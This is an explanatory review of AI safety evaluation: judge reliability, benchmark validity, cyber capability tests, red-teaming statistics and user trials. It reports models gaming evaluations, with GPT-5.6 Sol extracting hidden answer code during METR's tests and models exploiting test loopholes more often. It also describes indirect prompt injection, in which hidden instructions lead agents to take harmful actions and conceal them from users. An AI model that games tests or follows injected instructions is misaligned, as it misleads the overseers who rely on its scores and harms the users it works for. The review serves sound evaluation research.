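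*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. A judge validated on violent content may therefore be unreliable on investment advice, where a harmful answer can look ordinary.

Using several judges helps only if each one is reasonably good. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) labeled about 280,000 responses by majority vote among three open models, two of them small (eight billion parameters or fewer). All three agreed on only about 22% of the responses. Three judges guessing at random between two labels would all agree 25% of the time. A majority vote among such judges gives little reason to trust the resulting label.

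Rauh and colleagues add two practical concerns. Companies update their commercial models, so a score may be impossible to reproduce a year later. If the judge and the tested model have the same base model, they may also share its blind spots. The researchers who studied surface forms avoided the second problem by choosing a judge from a company whose models they were not testing.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

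Even an accurately scored benchmark may not measure the construct in its title. Desai and colleagues checked for this using a method from psychology. If two benchmarks both measure refusal, models that rank high on one should also rank high on the other, which is called convergence. Rankings should agree less when the benchmarks measure different constructs, which is called discrimination. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

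The researchers started with 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They dropped four because most models scored about the same and another four because formatting had distorted the rankings, which left 48 for the main analysis. The papers that introduced the benchmarks were often vague about what each was meant to measure, so the researchers grouped similar ones under a shared label, such as "bias" or "privacy".

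Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not. Their average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower, and many correlations among benchmarks of refusal, bias or safety detection were close to zero or negative. The gap between safety and capability widened from 0.21 for models released before October 2024 to 0.38 for later ones. A developer could therefore report only the bias benchmark on which its model ranked well.

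The researchers also tried to predict models' individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores should help only if the two benchmarks measure different things. They improved predictions by 0.012 when both benchmarks were labeled capability and by 0.032 when both were labeled safety, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Both gains are small, but the gain for safety benchmarks is nearly three times as large.

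Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between the safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean they are badly made, because some constructs have many dimensions that need not correlate. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, such as pulse and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Likewise, a model could treat men and women equally when it assesses job applicants and still tell sexist jokes, and both would count as evidence about bias. But weak agreement does mean that nobody should treat a result on one bias benchmark as a result on bias in general.

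The format of a benchmark also influenced the rankings. Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared format and a shared construct each contributed to the correlations between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used a model judge, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the effect of construct disappeared. Replacing the default judge with another model did not change this.

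This comparison can't fully separate the two effects, because every benchmark in it that used a model judge tested refusal, and the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench was the only refusal benchmark that didn't use one. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may also rank models similarly because generally capable models do well on both, rather than because software scores both in a similar way. The best evidence for a format effect is that the SG-Bench test's ranking of models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from the other refusal tests.

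Bias benchmarks showed a similar pattern even with no difference in judges. On average, the correlation between a benchmark's gender and race results was 0.72 higher than the correlation between its gender results and another benchmark's gender results. If the benchmarks were measuring a general gender bias, the second correlation should have been higher.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

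One of the most widely used bias tests, BBQ, may mainly measure reasoning. Each item in the 2022 test describes a social situation and asks a question with three possible answers. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered from the text. A model that picks John might be biased, but it might also have misread the question. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

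The difference matters because developers rely on BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). A developer whose model got better at logic could therefore report progress on bias without having worked on it. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named this problem of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They calculated a single measure of general capability from dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. In a post about the paper, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, they reported that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Many also correlated with the computing power used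 in training.

The underlying risk can still be real when the correlation is high. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer, but the developer can't claim that its safety work caused the improvement.

Desai and colleagues returned to the question two years later with a wider range of constructs, and their results only partly support the concern. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety constructs, but the average difference was only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The unsafe-behavior group includes WMDP, and models with more general knowledge can be expected to have more hazardous knowledge too.

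Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the clearest exception, because they measure something that general capability does not explain. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should decline, and over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. A refusal score needs an over-refusal score beside it, since a model that declined every request would get full marks for refusal.

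A test that is valid for its original purpose can also become invalid when other researchers use it for a new one. The best-known examples are Winogender and WinoBias, which were designed to test whether gender stereotypes affect how a system interprets pronouns. In the sentence "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", a system that takes "she" to mean the customer is following a stereotype about mechanics instead of the sentence's meaning. Developers adopted the two benchmarks as general bias tests because they also produce a convenient number for the association between gender and occupation.

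Rauh and colleagues traced how the framework was later reused. OpenAI drew on it to look for bias in images generated by DALL-E 2, although images contain no pronouns to resolve. They also traced the reuse of a 2019 test of whether text about different groups was more positive or negative. OpenAI modified this test for GPT-3, DeepMind expanded the prompts for its model Gopher, and Google then used those prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity in several languages. No single step was unreasonable, but by the end the prompts were being used to measure something different from what the original test measured. Rauh and colleagues recommend checking where a test came from and how its original purpose differs from the new one.

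### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark becomes saturated when it can no longer separate the models that people want to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that this can happen while scores are still well below perfect. They cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated. Age explained only part of the saturation, since 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old.

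Several well-known safety benchmarks are saturated. Desai and colleagues called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models continue a text with toxic language, and SALAD-Bench, a broad collection of harmful requests, were so saturated that the researchers stopped collecting results early. A new, harder set of prompts might still produce different scores for the same models, so saturation does not mean that toxic output is a solved problem.

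Contamination means test items have entered a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how this happens. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files or a blog post that discusses its questions. Later training data may include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Filters that remove exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

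Researchers can sometimes detect when a model has memorized a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models produced other items from the same benchmark, including the answer options. The paper proposes a corrected score that counts every leaked item as wrong. This probably overcorrects, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them, but it prevents memorized items from raising the score.

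Contamination is harder to define for safety benchmarks, because developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse only 520 published sentences has not become safer, but it would get the same score on those sentences as a safer model that has learned to refuse the whole category of requests. Reworded prompts can distinguish the two, as can test items the developer has never seen, which Bean and colleagues recommend keeping in reserve. They also note that a popular benchmark loses value even if none of its items leak, because developers gradually select the techniques that happen to work on it.

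### What fixed tests are good for

AILuminate is a standardized suite meant to address several of these problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first version in December 2024. It has about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialized advice. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts hidden for official tests, which makes contamination much less likely, and uses a group of models to score responses.

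The suite gives each system one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on a comparison with reference models, so "Good" means a system breaks the rules about as often as those models do, not that its failure rate is acceptable for a given use. The top grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000. At that level, the judges' errors can decide the grade. If they wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 500, even a perfect system would be unlikely to get the top grade.

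Fixed tests are best suited to regression checks, in which a developer runs the same items on each new version of a model to see whether anything has got worse. Many of the faults described above matter less here because they affect both versions. Even a saturated benchmark is useful, since a sudden drop from a near-perfect score is easy to notice. The developer has to keep the settings and the judge's version unchanged, and should read a sample of responses after any large change in the score, in case the new version has only adopted a style that the judge scores differently.

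Comparing different companies' models is harder, but fixed tests can do it reasonably well for common and explicit harms, such as instructions for violence. Judges recognize these harms fairly reliably, and identical prompts at least give every model the same task. The comparison is most informative when evaluators use hidden test items, report each hazard separately and also measure over-refusal. Two bias benchmarks, or two privacy benchmarks, can rank the same models in different orders, so a buyer should read the test items before relying on either kind of ranking.

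Fixed tests are poor at finding unknown failures because they cover only the problems their designers thought of. They also cannot put an upper limit on a dangerous capability, estimate how often users encounter harm, or show what people do after reading an answer. A hospital could reasonably use a benchmark to reject a product that fails basic tests, but it would need other evidence before deploying one that passes.

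## Capability tests and red teaming

Evaluators use capability tests to find the most a model can do, and red teaming to find inputs that make a system fail. Both are searches for the worst case, and their results depend on how hard the evaluators tried. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how much time and computing power went into it.

### Task suites

A task suite is a set of problems that a model has to solve by acting, rather than by picking an answer from a list. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Many cybersecurity suites consist of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a small target system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These tasks are easy to score because the agent either finds the text or doesn't.

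The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, also estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert. It can then calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in expert working time, at which the model succeeds with a given probability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may take more or less time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

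AISI tracks progress using time horizons. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the suite could hardly measure their horizons. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. Epoch AI, a research organization, points out that other cyber tests were also close to saturation, which hid a large gap between the two models in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

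### Simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task tests skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several computers. So evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can carry out a whole attack without harming anyone, as long as it stays inside the simulation.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI reported the first full completion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in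 the ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack the equipment.

In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

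Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If they had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have finished at least three completions ahead about 13% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower results also favor the newer version. However, one full completion is enough to set a lower bound on capability, so the comparison hardly matters for that purpose.

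The bound applies only to easy targets. AISI gave the agents access to the network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it doesn't know whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add defenses to future ranges.

There are also very few ranges. Experts usually design each one by hand, so a score may depend on the layout of one network. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that combines individual security flaws into larger networks and checks that an attack can work from start to finish. The software produced 1,148 ranges with 287 different attack paths. The leading agents were much better at breaking into the first computers than at continuing the attack through the network, a difference that single-flaw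 tasks cannot measure.

### Elicitation

A model may fail a test only because evaluators didn't draw out its full ability, so they can give it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more computing power. They can also test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared model performance on five benchmarks under the token budgets that evaluators typically use and under much larger ones. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When a model ran short of room for earlier work, it replaced that work with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

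| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

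The size of the budget increase doesn't explain the differences. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. But evaluators can't assume that the typical budget is enough. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the test did not reach the limit of what any of them could do.

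Weak elicitation can also hide progress, because newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget. AISI's time horizons have this problem because AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but the resulting horizons can't be used as an upper bound on a dangerous capability.

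The value of extra attempts depends partly on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Evaluators should therefore consider what feedback a real attacker would get. A hacker can often see immediately whether an exploit has worked, while someone following instructions for a dangerous chemical might not discover an error until much later.

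McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. They chose simple methods that work on any task, so their results are a minimum for what better elicitation could achieve. An attacker who builds tools for a specific task might do considerably better.

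### Scoring a model that cheats

Failed elicitation usually makes a model look too weak, but cheating can distort a score in either direction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

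METR's suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses them to estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
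|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated are unsatisfactory. Counting them as failures is fair if the question is whether the model completed the task as instructed. But it understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, so it is unsuitable for setting an upper bound on capability. Counting them as successes credits the model with abilities it may not have. Discarding them avoids both errors, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

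METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, so it was less independent than a successful test would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

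It might be better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR believes that the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions could help. The problem extends beyond one model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, which could lead developers to miss dangerous capabilities before release.

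### Who searches, and when they stop

Red teaming needs a different kind of effort, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will make a system fail. The main forms differ in who searches and what limits them:

| Form | Who searches | Usual budget | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Specialists in a subject or in attacking AI systems | Days or weeks of paid work | The end of the contract or the release date |
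| Crowd | Members of the public, often competing for prizes | A prize fund and a fixed period | The closing date |
| Automated | Software, often with a model that writes the inputs | A number of queries | The query limit, or a lack of new findings |

Experts can follow up on an odd reply that nobody had planned to look for. They can also recognize a dangerous answer in their own field, which is why developers ask biologists to test for biological risks. But their time is expensive, and a second team may test the same system quite differently.

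Automated red teaming is easier to repeat than manual red teaming. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with known problem prompts in six categories and have a model write new ones. Their software then alters the prompts over many rounds, keeping those that bring the target model closer to failure or differ from earlier ones, and discarding near copies. The search ends when it reaches the prompt limit or stops increasing its coverage.

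On one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, this search found 47 vulnerabilities, while human experts given the same number of queries found 12. Matching the number of queries favors software, because experts usually run out of time long before they run out of queries. The comparison also comes from the method's inventors and covers only one model. It is decent evidence that automation finds more vulnerabilities per query, but the result could differ if both had the same amount of money or time.

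A crowd of testers provides variety and can also show how much skill an attack requires. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. These percentages show how many people could get through, which a count of successful prompts would not.

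### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest exercises so far, which the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may then follow them instead of the user's.

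The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a model judge scored the reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation could not influence their choice of target.

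The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Participants still found a successful attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, which matters more than the success rate if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The number of successful attacks rose at a roughly constant rate for every model until the competition closed, so participants would probably have found more if they had had more time. However, many of these might have been variations on earlier attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

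Attacks that worked on the strongest model were also the most likely to work on others. Gray Swan reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that tests only with attacks collected from weak models could therefore badly overestimate its system's resistance.

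Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much. But "upper bound" is too strong, since more skilled attackers might have done better with the same information. The results also don't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges with an agent.

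### When attack success rates are comparable

Even within this competition, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for scoring. Dividing the successes by all attempts gives 3.2%, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Both figures are correct, but if one company reported the first and another the second, readers could conclude that two equally vulnerable systems were very different.

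Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons have this kind of fault. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense if the two probabilities answer the same question and the tests measure both accurately. In practice, evaluators have to match or correct for differences in three things:

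- **The threat model.** This specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what access and resources they have.
- **Sampling.** Evaluators may make one attempt per goal, or make hundreds and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works.
- **Scoring.** A judge must apply the criteria for success about equally well to both systems.

Their main example is an earlier paper's comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single answer after preparing the attack. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once for 98% of requests, so the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better.

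Repeated sampling can compete with elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. A large study of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best of them on this model, also after about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats repetition.

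Taking the best of many attempts can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that evaluators test systems A and B with 100 harmful requests. System A gives a harmful answer to any of them 2% of the time. System B gives a harmful answer to 10 of the requests half the time and never does so for the other 90. If k is the number of independent attempts per request, the expected share of requests with at least one success is:

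A: 1 − 0.98^k

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

System A looks safer with up to five attempts, and system B looks safer with six or more. System A may therefore be the better choice if each attacker gets only one chance, and system B may be if attackers can keep trying and the 10 weak points are not especially dangerous.

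Evaluators cannot correct the comparison afterwards if they know only the average success rate for single attempts. System B's average is 5%, and assuming every request had that rate would predict at least one success for 99.4% of requests after 100 attempts, instead of 10%. Evaluators need the results for each request, preferably as a curve of success against number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend that researchers fix the number of attempts in advance, so that nobody can later choose the number that gives the most flattering result.

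The judge errors described in the previous section may also differ between systems, which can distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more real failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each method of attack.

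The requests may not match the threat model either. In the study of 17 attacks, ten requests were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules in only one case and would clearly be acceptable in two. A system that answered those two would get a worse safety score even though its answers were acceptable.

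By these standards, the rankings within Gray Swan's competition are fairly credible. The models faced mostly the same scenarios and scoring rules, and most had between 130 and 160 attackers. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is too large to attribute to chance differences in who attacked which model. Smaller gaps are less reliable because a few skilled participants produced many of the successful attacks.

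Comparisons with Gray Swan's previous competition are much weaker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, and participants broke every model in every scenario. Claude Opus 4.5's much better result in the later competition might reflect real progress, but the scenarios had changed, attackers usually had to conceal their success, and there were far fewer attempts.

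### Discovery and measurement

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed past red-teaming exercises and found that the term "red teaming" covered activities with different and often vague purposes, methods and ways of reporting results. They warned that an unsystematic exercise could reassure the public without showing much about how safe a system is.

One reply is that red teaming is meant to discover failures, not to estimate how often they occur. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and criticize only exercises that produce success rates for comparison. A red team can provide what they call an "existence proof" of a failure, or find a problem that nobody had considered. The developer should fix a serious flaw even if the red teamer found it by accident.

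This argument is a good defense of open-ended expert work, but it applies less well to the large competitions. Their organizers choose the harmful actions in advance, so participants mostly find new ways to cause known failures. The automated search by Wei and colleagues likewise starts with six fixed categories. An expert who is free to explore has a better chance of finding a new category, though the expert's search is the hardest to reproduce.

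The reply also doesn't help a developer who cites red teaming as evidence that a product is safe. The developer is making a claim about attacks nobody found, and readers can't assess it without knowing who searched, what access they had, how long they searched and why they stopped. Recording these details would also let the next team look somewhere else.

Even a well-documented exercise goes out of date as developers change their models and attackers learn new methods. Gray Swan turned 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 paper into a benchmark, which developers can use to check whether old flaws have returned. It has kept running the competition to find new flaws, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

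## Controlled experiments with users

Benchmarks and red teams examine a system's output. To find out how the system affects its users, evaluators have to compare them with similar people who didn't have it. They may measure uplift, which is the change in what people can do with AI, or changes in users' beliefs, decisions or mood.

### How a randomized trial works

Suppose a hospital finds that patients who consult a chatbot before an appointment understand their illness better than patients who don't. The chatbot may have taught them something, but people who already knew some medicine may also have been keener to use it. The observed gap combines the two:

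users' average − non-users' average = effect of the chatbot on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot. This makes the groups with and without it alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can also adjust ordinary records for known differences between users and non-users, but they must then assume that no unknown difference matters. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats random assignment as the only credible way to estimate the causal effect of giving people access to AI. The paper, which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and economics into 33 guidelines, recommends that where a trial is impossible, researchers use the best available alternative and state their assumptions openly.

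The control condition is what the group without the AI gets instead. It could be nothing, a different tool, or whatever people normally use, and each option lets researchers answer a different question. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for an effect of the model.

The primary outcome is the one measure that will decide whether the trial found an effect. Researchers have to choose it in advance because, when a trial has many outcomes, at least one usually differs between groups by chance. If a chatbot affects none of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will differ at the usual 5% significance level. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan with the primary outcome, the sample size and the analysis before collecting data. Researchers may still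 depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, a depends on the significance level and b on the power. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no earlier evidence. To detect an effect of 0.3 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 175 people per group. The guidelines call for a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number to about 296 per group. Testing whether the effect differs between groups such as novices and experts takes about four times as many people.

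Even with random assignment, people given the AI may ignore it, and the control group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours or swap tips with each other. Researchers usually handle this by comparing people according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI. If access raises the average score by 4 points but only 80% of the people given access used the AI, the effect on those who used it is about 5 points, assuming that access made no difference to the other 20% and that nobody in the control group used it.

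Some researchers reject this approach for uplift studies. After a pilot in a biology laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense for such work, because regulators don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer. It argued that a close description of how people use the tool would be more useful. That is sensible for a small exploratory study. But if a developer claims that a model gives novices no meaningful help, a study too small to detect such help can't support the claim.

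### The public and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario about a patient with an everyday medical problem and imagined being that patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

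The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with what people already do, rather than with no help.

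The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

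Participants did far worse than the models. In every chatbot group, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), though it too succeeded less than half the time.

The chatbots made no significant difference to the level-of-care results. With 600 responses per group, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, but the actual chance was somewhat lower because most participants gave two responses. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but a benefit of a few points remains possible.

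The table shows that the models had enough knowledge to name a relevant condition almost every time, but participants often didn't give them enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

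More information was lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The scoring may account for some of the drop in accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favors longer lists.

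The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on an ordinary benchmark poorly predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded. The gap varied from scenario to scenario, so subtracting a fixed amount from the benchmark score would not have predicted the participants' results.

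A trial with medical students had a very different result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 34 students with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The tasks in the two trials also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to medical training alone. But medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognize a plausible suggestion, and the public struggled with both. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that results for its staff apply to its patients, or the reverse.

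### Chatbots and loneliness

The emotional effects of using a chatbot may take weeks to appear, whereas a medical decision takes minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly varied whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

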